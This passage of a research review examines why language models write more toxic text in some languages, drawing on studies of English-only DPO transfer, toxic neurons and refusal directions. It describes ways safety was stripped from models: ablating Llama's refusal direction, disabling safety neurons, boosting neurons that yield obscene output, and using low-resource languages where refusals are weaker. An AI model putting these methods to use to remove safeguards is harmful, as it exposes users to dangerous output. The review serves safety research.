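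Both kinds work with DPO, the preference-tuning method in most of the experiments below. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred text $y^+$ and a rejected text $y^-$, DPO minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to a text, $\pi_0$ is the same probability before tuning, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the training holds the model to its starting point. The loss falls as the preferred text becomes more probable, relative to the rejected one, than it was before tuning. If all the pairs are in English, the loss does not directly train the model's Hindi output, which changes only to the extent that the model uses the same parts of its network for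 both languages.

Yong and colleagues note that training against toxic wording seems to carry over between languages, while refusal training often does not, and they call for research into why. One plausible reason is that a model can avoid an insult by choosing another word, but to refuse a harmful request it must first recognise the harm in the language of the request. If so, a lack of Zulu refusal data could leave a model willing to give bomb-making instructions in Zulu without making its wording more toxic.

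### Tuned models are less toxic than base models

Tuning lowers toxicity enough that weaker tuning in some languages could produce the gap. In Jain and colleagues' tests, base models had an average toxicity of 0.281. Instruction-tuned models scored 0.40 standard deviations lower (Cohen's *d*), and preference-tuned models 0.43 lower. If the standard deviation is about 0.2, as in the study's multilingual results, this is a drop of roughly 0.08. GPT-3.5's gap between Indonesian and the high-resource group was 0.02, so tuning that was a quarter less effective in Indonesian would create a gap of that size.

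However, instruction-tuned and preference-tuned models differed by only 0.02 standard deviations. The choice of preference-tuning method also made little difference when Jain and colleagues compared models trained on the same data. This suggests that most of the benefit comes with instruction tuning, and that a shortage of preference data may matter less than people assume. The evidence is not conclusive, because the instruction-tuned and preference-tuned groups contain different models.

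Apertus allows a cleaner comparison because its base and tuned versions share the same pretraining. On PolygloToxicityPrompts, Neuwinger and colleagues measured 45.9% toxic output for the 8-billion-parameter base model and 4.7% for its developers' tuned version. They give one figure per model across all languages, so we can't tell whether tuning helped some languages more than others.

Jain and colleagues also compared two tuned versions of Gemma 7B, an open Google model. One was trained on preference data from humans and the other, Zephyr, on preference data from an AI model. Both datasets were only in English. Zephyr was less toxic in English, while the version trained on human preferences was less toxic in the other languages.

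This comparison shows that the better model in English can be the worse one in other languages. Jain and colleagues offer two possible reasons: Zephyr's DPO training may have weakened its other languages, and an AI judge's toxicity ratings may be closer to Perspective API's than a person's are. The comparison does not prove that English data fail to protect other languages, and it cannot show what non-English preference data would have done, because neither version had any.

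The same study's Llama 2 and Mistral models provide better support. They were more toxic in Italian than in four larger languages only after tuning, which apparently reduced toxicity more in the larger languages.

### What English-only preference data do in 17 languages

If models stay toxic in Hindi because nobody tuned them in Hindi, tuning them only in English should leave their Hindi output about as toxic as before. Li, Yong and Bach (2024) tested this in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*. They trained six models with DPO on 24,576 English pairs, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same prompt. They tested the models on RTP-LX, the human-translated prompts, in all 17 languages that Perspective API supports, sampling 25 short continuations per prompt.

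| Model | Toxicity probability before | After | Average toxicity before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% | 0.121 | 0.028 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% | 0.122 | 0.033 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% | 0.139 | 0.054 |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% | 0.142 | 0.061 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% | 0.184 | 0.063 |
| Aya-23 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% | 0.150 | 0.062 |

English is only one of the 17 languages, so it cannot account for drops this large. Even if mGPT had produced no toxic English after tuning, its average toxicity probability in the other 16 languages would be just 4.1%. The comparison is also within each language, so a constant error in Perspective API would cancel out in the averages.

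Average toxicity fell by 57% to 77%. The larger models improved less, probably because the team trained only a small set of added parameters in them, less than 2% of the total, to save computing power. When the team tried both methods on the smaller BLOOM model, it stayed more toxic when they trained only the added parameters.

The tuning made continuations less predictable, as measured by another language model, and made the larger models' output less varied. But about 40% of the prompts contain toxic words, and a polite continuation of an abusive sentence is bound to be a little less predictable. BLOOM 7.1B kept its scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning in Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese, so the training doesn't seem to have lowered toxicity just by making the model worse at languages other than English.

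In mGPT, expected maximum toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech, which Li, Yong and Bach link to how differently the model represents these languages and English. Hindi and Czech also had the most toxic output in PolygloToxicityPrompts. This overlap is the best reason to think that weak transfer from English contributes to how languages rank in toxicity. The overlap is only partial, because Jain and colleagues do not single out Korean as especially toxic.

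The classifier could exaggerate this pattern. Suppose tuning cuts true average toxicity from 0.12 to 0.03, a fall of 75%. If Perspective API adds 0.05 to every score in that language, the measured fall is from 0.17 to 0.08, or only 53%. A language with inflated scores would therefore seem to benefit less. Yet German and Portuguese, the languages with the best-documented problems, were among those that improved most, so this is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. (The German error may grow in proportion to the score, in which case it would hardly change the percentages.)

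### Do languages differ before tuning?

If scarce tuning data were the only cause, base models would be equally toxic in every language. Li, Yong and Bach show each language's starting toxicity only in charts, but *From One to Many* (Pozzobon, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) gives averages for the same base model, mGPT. The study used 600 machine-translated sentences about groups of people, originally written to detect bias.

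mGPT's expected maximum toxicity was 0.37 across six high-resource languages (English, Italian, French, Portuguese, Spanish and Russian) and 0.44 across English, Portuguese, Russian, Arabic, Hindi and Korean. If English, Portuguese and Russian, which are in both sets, averaged 0.37, then Arabic, Hindi and Korean must have averaged 0.51. Even if the shared languages averaged 0.40, the other three would have averaged 0.48. On this measure, mGPT was already more toxic in Arabic, Hindi and Korean before any preference tuning.

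Pozzobon and colleagues warn against comparing such scores between languages, because even simple toxic sentences that should be equally rude in every language got different scores. The direction of the error is unclear here. When they translated 1,000 toxic English comments, the scores fell in every language but Portuguese, which suggests that the classifier does not overstate toxicity in Arabic, Hindi or Korean. But it gave higher toxicity scores to the Hindi and Korean versions of the Aya team's harmless prompts.

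In other models, Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification*, found the highest toxicity in English before they did any tuning of their own, so toxicity does not always start higher outside English. But at least mGPT seems to show a difference that tuning data cannot have caused, because the model had not been tuned.

### A gap that appears with safety tuning

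Llama 8B provides the strongest evidence for the scarcity explanation, and also a good reason to doubt its simple form. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment* started from a version of the model that others had "ablated". Ablation disables most refusals by removing the average difference between the model's internal activity on harmful and on harmless instructions. The paper then used DPO to train the model to refuse again, with either 2,889 English pairs or 34,668 pairs spread equally over 12 languages.

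The table gives the percentage of prompts that led to a harmful output. The high-resource languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The low-resource ones are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, of which PolygloToxicityPrompts covers only Polish and Czech.

| Llama 8B version | RTP-LX: high | RTP-LX: low | PolygloToxicityPrompts: high | PolygloToxicityPrompts: low |
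|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablated | 20.55% | 15.69% | 19.35% | 19.31% |
| Meta's instruction-tuned version | 2.76% | 8.82% | 5.93% | 11.50% |
| Ablated, then English pairs | 1.56% | 0.42% | 3.34% | 2.11% |
| Ablated, then pairs in 12 languages | 2.30% | 2.16% | 3.44% | 1.85% |

In Meta's version of the model, the toxicity rate was two to three times as high in low-resource languages as in the others. In the ablated version, which has its refusals disabled, it was no higher. On RTP-LX, ablation raised the Spanish rate from 2.61% to 31.02%, but the Latvian rate only from 10.04% to 10.24%. Meta's safety tuning evidently reduced toxicity far more in Spanish than in Latvian, as we would expect if the tuning data were mostly in widely spoken languages.

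But the gap then closed without any data in the languages concerned. After training on English pairs alone, the model had lower rates in the low-resource languages than in the high-resource ones on both tests. (The paper's text gives 0.99% for the low-resource languages on RTP-LX, but this is the average for all 12 languages.) On RTP-LX, training on the English pairs lowered toxicity more than training on a dataset 12 times as large that included every language tested. All the retrained versions had low rates, so the differences between them matter much less than the fact that English data was enough.

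Some of this success may come from the model switching to English. In a separate test with harmful requests, the English-trained version answered only 45% of German questions in German and 23% of Slovak questions in Slovak. A refusal in English counts as safe, even though someone who reads only Slovak can't understand it. The version trained on 12 languages often switched too, answering only 22% of French questions in French, so switching alone does not explain why the English pairs did as well.

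We should also interpret these numbers carefully. The ablated model is a chat model with one ability removed, not a base model, and three other language models judged the outputs for harm, not rudeness.

Training on data in more languages clearly improved refusals in the larger model, Llama 70B, which almost always answered in the right language. After training on only English pairs, it gave harmful answers to 9.06% of harmful requests in the low-resource languages and 19.80% in Slovenian. With pairs in all 12 languages, these rates fell to 0.77% and 1.47%. The larger number of pairs does not fully explain the improvement, because training on 17,334 pairs in the six high-resource languages still left the low-resource rate at 5.18%. The researchers conclude that English-only training is not enough for safety across languages. That conclusion is fair for refusals, but their toxicity results,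 which cover only the smaller model, do not support extending it to toxic wording.

### Does adding data in more languages help?

Pozzobon and colleagues compared data that people wrote in each language with machine translations of English comments. One of their methods, DExperts, trains a copy of the model on non-toxic text and another on toxic text, then uses both to adjust the original model's choice of the next word:

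$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(z + \alpha\,(z^{+} - z^{-})\big)$$

The three $z$ terms are the scores that the original, non-toxic and toxic models give to each possible next word. Softmax turns the combined scores into probabilities. A word becomes less likely if the toxic model favours it more than the non-toxic one does. The researchers set $\alpha$, the strength of the adjustment, to 2. Their other method, Goodtriever, looks up similar toxic and non-toxic examples in a database instead of training extra models.

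In the six high-resource languages, DExperts cut expected maximum toxicity by 28% with original data and 32% with translations, while Goodtriever cut it by 38% and 44%. If translations work at least as well as original text, a shortage of original data should be fairly easy to overcome. But the translations may have had an unfair advantage, since much of Perspective API's training data was also translated from English.

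Giving every language the same amount of data did not always reduce toxicity equally. When all languages had translations of the same comments, DExperts reduced toxicity by 36% in the high-resource languages but only 12% in Arabic, Hindi and Korean. When each language had translations of different comments, the reduction in those three rose to 43%, slightly more than in the high-resource group. Each language had the same number of examples in both cases, so the greater variety of examples across all languages probably caused the improvement. This suggests that the models learned about toxicity in languages such as Hindi partly from examples in other languages.

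Beniwal and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on English alone slightly raised average toxicity, while fine-tuning on Spanish or German alone lowered it. They used only about 300 neutral sentences per language and no toxic examples. The result for English could be due to the small amount of data or the lack of toxic text to learn from. Li, Yong and Bach used nearly 25,000 pairs that showed the model both what to write and what to avoid, so their success with English may not apply to every kind of tuning.

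In the newest and broadest experiment, Neuwinger and colleagues fine-tuned models on refusals and harmless answers from MSafeTemp, mixed with general instructions, and then applied DPO. The table shows four models that their developers had already tuned. The toxicity results again come from PolygloToxicityPrompts. The last two columns give the share of harmful HarmBench requests, translated into many languages, that the models answered.

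| Model | Toxic output before | After | Harmful requests answered before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 4.7% | 5.8% | 10.3% | 1.4% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 7.8% | 6.1% | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 7.0% | 5.7% | 21.5% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.4% | 6.1% | 15.9% | 2.0% |

The models became much better at refusing, including in languages missing from the training data. Their toxicity hardly changed, falling slightly in two models and rising slightly in the other two. This agrees with the earlier finding that refusal training left Aya's unprompted toxicity about the same. If a lack of multilingual refusal data were a major cause of toxic wording, training on more than a million prompts in 44 languages should have reduced it noticeably.

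The same training did reduce the Apertus base model's toxicity from 45.9% to 7.1%, but the developers' ordinary tuning had already reduced it to 4.7%. A base model seems to need some tuning to stop continuing toxic text in the same tone, and extra refusals seem to add little after that.

In all five experiments, toxic output was lower after DPO than after fine-tuning alone. In the tuned Apertus model, for example, fine-tuning raised the toxic share of output from 4.7% to 11.7%, and DPO lowered it to 5.8%. So preference pairs can reduce toxic wording even when their main purpose is to teach refusals, although here their effect was mostly to reverse the increase from fine-tuning.

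### How large a gap scarcity could leave

The transfer results make it possible to estimate how much scarcity might matter. Let $B_L$ be a model's average toxicity in language $L$ before tuning, and $r_L$ the share of it that tuning removes. After tuning, the gap between languages A and B is

$$B_A(1 - r_A) - B_B(1 - r_B)$$

If languages A and B both started at Llama 3's average toxicity of 0.184, and English tuning removed 50% of the toxicity in A and 70% in B, the gap would be 0.037. These percentages are invented, but the gap is within the range of 0.02 to 0.05 that Jain and colleagues measured for Indonesian. Weak transfer could therefore produce a gap as large as the measured one even if the base model were equally toxic in both languages.

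Unequal toxicity before tuning could also produce a gap, even if tuning transferred equally well to both languages. If toxicity started at 0.20 in language A and 0.15 in language B, and tuning removed 66% in both, a gap of 0.017 would remain, close to GPT-3.5's. Distinguishing these two cases requires scores for each language before and after tuning, which few of these studies publish.

The evidence that scarcity explains the gap is weaker for Indonesian than for Hindi or Czech, because Li, Yong and Bach do not list Indonesian among the languages where English tuning worked poorly. A direct test would tune a model on English preference pairs about toxic wording, then add the same number of new pairs in either Hindi or English. If the Hindi pairs reduced toxicity in Hindi by much more, the shortage of Hindi data would be a cause of the toxicity that remains after the initial English tuning.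 If the English pairs worked just as well, developers could reduce much of that toxicity without collecting Hindi data.

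## Why does English safety training reach some languages less than others?

Training a model in English to avoid toxic wording carries over to other languages because models use some of the same neurons to produce toxic words in many languages. It seems to carry over best to languages that the model represents similarly to English. Those also tend to be the languages with the most training text, and experiments have not yet separated the effect of similarity from the effect of the amount of text. Later work on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters also finds shared components, but its results conflict on what predicts how well the training carries over.

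### How a neuron promotes a word

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called its state here, and updates that state layer by layer. In each layer, attention brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network then works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model compares the state with a vector for every token in its vocabulary. The more closely a token's vector matches the state, the more likely the model is to write that token next.

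The output of a feed-forward layer is a sum of contributions, one from each of its *n* neurons:

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \sigma(k_j \cdot x)\, v_j$$

Here $x$ is the current state. The key vector $k_j$ is the pattern that neuron $j$ detects, so the product $k_j \cdot x$ is large when the state matches it. The function $\sigma$ gives the neuron's activation by keeping positive products and turning negative ones into roughly zero. The neuron then adds its value vector $v_j$, scaled by that activation, to the state.

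Here is an invented layer with two neurons and a state of only two numbers, $x = (1, 2)$.

| | Key vector | Product with $x$ | Activation | Value vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | (0, 1) | 2 | 2 | (0, 3) | (0, 6) |
| Neuron 2 | (1, −1) | −1 | 0 | (4, 0) | (0, 0) |

The layer adds (0, 6) to the state. Suppose a Spanish obscenity has the token vector (0.1, 1), a German one has (0.2, 0.9), and the English word "table" has (1, 0). The layer raises each word's score by the dot product of its vector with (0, 6), which is 6 for the Spanish word, 5.4 for the German one and 0 for "table". A single neuron has made obscene words more likely in both languages, because their token vectors point in nearly the same direction. If training cut the neuron's activation from 2 to 0.2, both increases would shrink by 90%.

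### Toxic neurons in mGPT

Li, Yong and Bach searched for such neurons in mGPT, the 1.3-billion-parameter base model that became much less toxic in 17 languages after preference tuning in English. It has 24 layers with 8,192 neurons each, or 196,608 in total.

They first trained a probe, a single vector whose product with the model's final-layer state predicts whether a text is toxic. The training data came from about 160,000 labelled English comments. The probe classified 94.3% of the held-out comments correctly, but always answering "non-toxic" would have been right about 90% of the time.

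They then kept the 100 value vectors closest in direction to the probe. A value vector has no effect unless its neuron is active, so they gave mGPT English prompts from RTP-LX and recorded the neurons' activations over the next 20 tokens. On average, 36 of the 100 neurons were active.

Comparing a value vector with every token vector shows which words it promotes. One promotes "porn" and words for "sex" or "sexual" in several languages, such as "sexo", "sexuelle" and "sessuale". Another promotes words for women and girls in at least nine languages. The researchers label this second vector as sexual content, although most of the words are harmless on their own.

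Only five of the 36 vectors have a sexual theme. Others promote words about crime, insults or political controversy. The researchers found no toxic theme in 16 of them, some of which promote little more than word endings or capital letters.

The researchers ran two interventions to test whether the neurons affect what mGPT writes. In the first, they raised the activation of four sexual-content neurons and prompted the model with "I want to" in English, Chinese, French and Spanish. The continuations became obscene in all four languages. In French, for example, "to be a good man" became a wish for casual sex.

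In the second experiment, they lowered the activations of all 36 neurons, about 0.02% of the total. Average toxicity across the 17 languages fell 82%, from 0.175 to 0.032. This is good evidence that mGPT uses some of the same neurons to produce toxic text in different languages. The search relied on an English probe and English prompts, so it could not have found a neuron that promotes insults only in Hindi, but the large fall limits how much such neurons could contribute to average toxicity.

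Li, Yong and Bach do not describe a comparison with 36 randomly chosen neurons. Such a control would strengthen the result, because a large enough change to a model's activations could also lower toxicity by garbling the text.

### How English tuning suppresses them

After DPO on English pairs, the average activation of the 36 neurons fell in every language. Li, Yong and Bach build on earlier research on English, which found that DPO leaves a model able to write toxic text but trains it to avoid activating the neurons responsible.

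A comparison of training methods fits this explanation. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, trained four tuned models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on much the same English pairs. DPO lowered expected maximum toxicity, averaged over 16 other languages, in all four models. In Aya 23, it fell from 0.541 to 0.318. Fine-tuning only on the preferred, non-toxic texts from the same pairs instead raised toxicity in all four, to 0.576 in Aya 23, so learning which texts to avoid seems to have been essential.

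The reduction in toxicity in Aya 23 did not come from switching to English, because the researchers scored only output in the language of the prompt and the model switched no more often than before. Llama 3.1 did switch languages more often after DPO. English training also made both Aya models less fluent in other languages, even where it reduced toxicity.

### Why the effect is uneven

A neuron can be active in two languages and still respond differently to training in one of them. To see how, take neuron 1 from the invented layer and suppose that English training subtracts a multiple $a$ of the English state from its key vector. Its product with the state in another language *L* then changes by

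$$\Delta = -a\,(x_{\text{English}} \cdot x_L)$$

The drop is larger when the two states align more closely. With $a = 0.4$, the key vector changes from (0, 1) to (−0.4, 0.2). The table shows the result for sentences with the same meaning in three languages, again with invented states.

| Language | State | Activation before | Activation after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | (1, 2) | 2.0 | 0 | 100% |
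| Spanish | (0.8, 1.9) | 1.9 | 0.06 | 97% |
| Hindi | (−1, 1.5) | 1.5 | 0.7 | 53% |

Before training, the neuron is active in all three languages. English training almost switches it off in Spanish but only halves its activation in Hindi. This is a simplification, because real training changes weights throughout the model.

Li, Yong and Bach used sentence retrieval to measure alignment in real models. For each of 200 toxic prompts available in every language studied, they checked whether the English sentence with the closest internal representation was its translation. They did this at every layer and averaged the accuracy.

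In mGPT, languages with higher retrieval accuracy tended to have larger percentage falls in expected maximum toxicity after English tuning (correlation 0.73). The seven Romance and Germanic languages other than English had the highest accuracy and the largest falls, while Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech had the smallest falls. The correlation also held in BLOOM 1.7B (0.59), BLOOM 7.1B (0.66) and Llama 2 7B (0.78).

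### Is alignment with English the cause?

A correlation over 17 languages is imprecise. For mGPT, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.4 to 0.9. Even that range assumes the languages are independent cases, but the seven Romance and Germanic languages resemble one another and cluster tightly. Much of the correlation may come from the difference between those seven and the other ten.

The languages in the cluster share many things with English besides similar internal representations. They use the Latin script, have many related words and usually put the verb before the object. Li, Yong and Bach point out that the four languages that gained least also had the least text in mGPT's training data.

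Czech helps a little to separate these possibilities. It is an Indo-European language in the Latin script, yet it gained about as little as Korean, so sharing a family and script with English is not enough to ensure good transfer. Its small share of the training text is a more plausible reason for the small gain. Li, Yong and Bach suggest that limited text leaves a language poorly aligned with English, which weakens transfer. On that view, alignment and the amount of text are two steps in the same explanation. But the amount of text could also matter for reasons unrelated to English.

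Neplenbroek and colleagues compared several predictors in the four tuned models and two of their base versions. The table shows each predictor's rank correlation with the reduction in toxicity after English DPO. Positive values mean that languages scoring higher on the predictor tended to improve more. The researchers used each language's share of Common Crawl to estimate how much text in that language the models had seen.

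| Model | Similarity to English representations | Share of web text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 2 9B, tuned | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | −0.08 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Aya 23 8B | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | −0.47 | −0.04 |

A language's similarity to English was a good predictor of transfer only in the Gemma base model, and in Aya Expanse the relationship was reversed. A language's share of web text was a more consistent predictor, except in the two Aya models. Similarity in language family, location or syntax did not correlate significantly with the reduction in toxicity in any model.

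This weakens the alignment explanation but is not an exact replication, because the measures differ. Neplenbroek and colleagues measured how similar a sentence's representation was to that of its English translation. Retrieval tests whether the translation's representation is closer to the sentence's than that of any other English sentence. A model can score high on similarity but low on retrieval if it gives all sentences similar representations.

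The evidence for web text is not strong either. The researchers report correlations significant at the 1% level in all the Gemma and Llama models. But with one measurement per language, a rank correlation over 16 or 17 languages would need to be about 0.6 to reach that level, and only the Gemma base model's correlation is close to that.

Aya's developers deliberately trained it on 23 languages, including every language tested here except Swedish. This may have evened out the differences that web text creates in other models. It may also mean that Common Crawl poorly reflects Aya's training data, although a language's share of Aya's own instruction data did not predict transfer either.

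Dutch gained little in the newer models, even though it is one of English's closest relatives and belonged to the cluster that gained most in mGPT. Neplenbroek and colleagues attribute this to limited training data. Their way of measuring may also explain part of it, since they report changes in toxicity scores rather than percentage changes, and a language that starts with a low score has less room to fall. Jain and colleagues found that Dutch scores were among the lowest.

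Weak transfer also does not imply that a model's output in a language ends up more toxic than its English output. Before this training, all seven tuned models that Neplenbroek and colleagues evaluated were more toxic in English. Their expected maximum toxicity ranged from 0.57 to 0.74 in English, and their averages over the other languages from 0.40 to 0.54. The prompts were meant to provoke toxicity, so this pattern may not hold in ordinary use. Unequal transfer can explain why toxicity falls less in Hindi than in Spanish, but it does not necessarily explain a gap between English and the other languages.

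### What newer models share across languages

*Qwen-Scope* (2026) supports a middle position, in which a model's processing of toxicity is partly shared across languages. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity down into many features that are each active for only a few kinds of text, and compared the features most closely associated with toxicity in each language. The overlap was clear but uneven, and it depended on how closely related the languages were. It was greatest in the middle layers. Features found in English also helped to detect toxic text in other languages, although recognising toxicity is a different task from writing it.

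Most of the other recent studies concern refusals of harmful requests. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) measured, in 14 languages, the average difference between a model's internal activity on harmful requests and on harmless ones. The direction of that difference was nearly the same in every language. However, the two kinds of request were less clearly separated outside English, so the model had a weaker signal for when to refuse.

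This resembles the invented example, where languages share a neuron but activate it differently. But separation does not reliably predict how safe the model is in a language. In Llama 3.1, separation was better in Yoruba (0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect) than in German (0.22), yet the model refused harmful requests far more reliably in German.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, came closer to testing cause and effect. In Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, they found attention neurons that mattered for harmful requests but not for ordinary ones. When they disabled these neurons in Qwen, the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 15.6% to 41.5%, averaged across languages. Disabling the same number of random neurons changed that share very little.

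They then disabled only the neurons that each language shared with English. In languages other than English, Qwen's rate rose from 18.1% to 27.6% and Llama's from 34.3% to 40.7%. Languages that shared fewer of these neurons with English also had weaker safety. Zhang and colleagues conclude that other languages rely strictly on the shared neurons. But the rates rose much less than when the team disabled all the safety neurons, so language-specific ones probably matter too.

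Training on English data alone had inconsistent effects on refusals. On one test, it cut Llama's rate of harmful answers from 30.2% to 7.2% but raised Gemma 2's from 7.8% to 42.9%. Adding translated examples brought both rates below 1%. Even when the translations included no Bengali, Llama's rate of harmful answers in Bengali fell from 66–73% to 13–15% on two tests. Data in several languages may therefore teach a model something more general than English data can.

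In *SEDATE*, Basu, Das and colleagues (2026) looked for a shared "aggression" circuit, meaning neurons that were active mainly on aggressive text in all of seven languages. They then damped these neurons while steering the model towards non-aggressive text. This made the output safer in all seven languages, but usually most in English. In the Llama base model, a measure of harm fell by 0.43 in English and by 0.13 to 0.20 in the other six. It also fell by 0.21 in Portuguese and 0.05 in Arabic, which the team had not used to find the neurons.

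The texts labeled "aggressive" were harmful questions and answers, so the study provides little evidence about insults. Its main text gives no figure for how many neurons the languages share. The team also combined damping with steering, so damping the neurons may explain only part of the result.

The parts of a model that languages share can also spread damage from one language to another. Dan and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Poppi and colleagues in which fine-tuning a model on a small toxic dataset in one language made it less safe in others.

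Like Li, Yong and Bach, these studies find that languages share components for safety, and two of them link weaker sharing to greater distance from English or to weaker safety. None repeats the mGPT experiment on toxic wording in a larger model, and the models they test are still small compared with leading commercial ones.

Researchers could separate the effect of alignment from that of the amount of text by training small models on equal amounts of Spanish, Hindi and Korean, then tuning each on English pairs. If Hindi and Korean still improved less than Spanish, a shortage of text could not be the whole reason. In a second set of models, they could pair some of the Hindi sentences with English translations, keeping the total amount of Hindi fixed. This should bring the Hindi and English representations closer together. If English tuning then reduced Hindi toxicity more than it did in the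 first set, that would be direct evidence that alignment matters.

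## Does weaker language competence make output more toxic?

Models do not clearly write more toxic text in languages they know badly. Within a model family, larger models usually write slightly more toxic text than smaller ones unless their developers have tuned them well. Weak command of a language seems to make safety tuning less effective against harmful requests, but it is still unclear whether it also makes tuning less effective against unprompted insults and obscenities.

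The answer also matters for noisy web text, which could raise toxicity mainly by leaving a model worse at the language.

### Three versions of the explanation

"Weak competence" could lead to toxic output in three quite different ways.

- The model may misjudge which words are offensive. Someone learning Czech can pick up a vulgar word without realising how vulgar it is, and a model that has seen few examples of the word could make the same mistake.
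- The model may lose the thread. As its text becomes less coherent, it may drift towards whatever is common on poor web pages, such as pornography or spam.
- The model may fail to recognise a situation that calls for restraint, such as a harmful request, and so not apply what it learned in safety tuning.

Failure to recognise the situation has the most direct evidence, but that evidence comes from harmful requests. The other two explanations are conjectures, though there is a hint that models misjudge offensive words. Dan and colleagues describe studies in which language models judged the toxicity of texts. The models handled unfamiliar kinds of text well, but their scores were poorly calibrated and sometimes clashed with local norms. However, a model that misjudges a finished text will not necessarily choose offensive words when it writes.

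### Short completions can hide toxicity

BLOOMZ 560M had the lowest average toxicity of the multilingual models that Jain and colleagues compared across all 17 languages, and GPT-3.5 had the highest. BLOOMZ 560M is by far the weaker of the two. Its completions averaged 96 characters, compared with 209 for Aya 101 and 524 for GPT-3.5. They suspect that its toxicity was low because its completions were short and poor.

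A longer text is more likely to contain something offensive. If every stretch of 96 characters had an independent 2% chance of containing an insult, a text of 524 characters would contain one about 10% of the time. The effect of length on the toxicity score is harder to predict, because Perspective API scores the whole text and one insult counts for less in a long polite passage.

Completion length does not fully explain the differences in toxicity. Aya's completions were less than half as long as GPT-3.5's, yet its average toxicity in Indonesian was almost the same (0.212 against 0.216). BLOOMZ 560M also looks worse than GPT-3.5 by toxicity probability, as it wrote at least one toxic continuation for 31.1% of the Indonesian prompts, compared with 27.1% for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5's toxic continuations were probably concentrated on fewer prompts.

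The published lengths are averages over all languages. If a model also produces shorter continuations in its weaker languages, its scores in those languages will tend to understate its toxicity, and the true gap between languages could be larger than the measured one. Cutting all continuations to the same length before scoring them would remove most of this problem.

### Larger models and toxicity in English

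Pythia is a family of English base models that differ in size but share the same training text, so comparing them mostly isolates the effect of size. Jain and colleagues found that average toxicity rose with size and levelled off near 2.8 billion parameters. Models with more than a billion parameters scored at least 0.3 standard deviations higher than the smallest, which has 70 million. The difference between the 2.8-billion and 12-billion models was at most 0.1.

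Jain and colleagues suggest that toxic text is rare enough that only fairly large models learn to reproduce it. Size was correlated with toxicity only within a single model family. Across all the base models they tested, the correlation was 0.015.

This is evidence against the idea that weaker models write more toxic text, but it does not settle the question for other languages. A small Pythia model was trained on the full range of English web text and lacked the capacity to learn it all. A large model that is weak in Hindi has plenty of capacity but was trained on little Hindi text. It might have learned common Hindi insults without learning the contexts in which people avoid them.

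The prompts also make this result more likely, because half of them came from toxic documents and a capable base model will continue a toxic document faithfully. After a harmless prompt, the same skill could make the output less toxic.

Pythia also dates from 2023 and had no tuning, unlike the models most people use. Jain and colleagues found no steady trend with size in two tuned families. As models got larger, toxicity fell and then rose in Llama 2 Chat, but rose and then fell in Tulu 2. The smaller models all differed from the largest ones by less than 0.15 standard deviations.

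### Larger models in other languages

Some results from other languages agree with the Pythia curve. The table compares the smallest and largest models tested in four families. The first three rows, from Jain and colleagues, show average toxicity, and the Finnish row shows the percentage of texts classified as toxic.

| Model family | Language | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ, 560M to 7.1B | Indonesian | 0.163 | 0.222 |
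| Llama 2 base, 7B to 13B | Italian | 0.256 | 0.286 |
| Swallow, instruction-tuned, 7B to 70B | Japanese | 0.159 | 0.145 |
| Finnish base models, 185M to 13B | Finnish | 1.66% | 2.37% |

The BLOOMZ results fit the competence explanation especially poorly. The toxicity gap between Indonesian and the high-resource languages was about 0.02 in the two smallest versions and at least 0.04 in the larger ones. If competence explained the gap, it should shrink with model size, because larger versions presumably know Indonesian better. The change in completion length could account for some of the increase, as could larger gains in skill in the high-resource languages.

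*FinGPT* (2023) provides the best evidence here on unprompted toxicity because its Finnish models received no prompt, only the marker that separates one text from the next. A Finnish classifier then scored what they wrote. The share of toxic texts rose with each increase in model size. If incoherent writing tended to become abusive, the smallest model should have had the highest share, but it had the lowest.

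Larger models in this family were not always more skilled. The 13-billion-parameter model did worse on the team's Finnish tests than the 8-billion one, perhaps because it had seen the same text too many times in training. The share of output that was toxic was almost identical, at 2.37% for the 13-billion model and 2.32% for the 8-billion one.

These differences are small compared with the effect of training data. Two older Finnish models, whose developer had not filtered the training text for toxicity, produced toxic text 5.2% to 5.4% of the time. They differed from the newer models in other ways too, but the contrast suggests that training data affects toxicity more than language competence does.

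Toxicity falls instead in Swallow, a model family adapted to Japanese, but only by about a tenth of a standard deviation. This is weak evidence that better language competence reduces toxicity once a model has been tuned. The English results also fit the competence explanation badly, since all seven tuned models that Neplenbroek and colleagues tested were most toxic in English, presumably the language they knew best.

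### Safety tuning in languages a model barely knows

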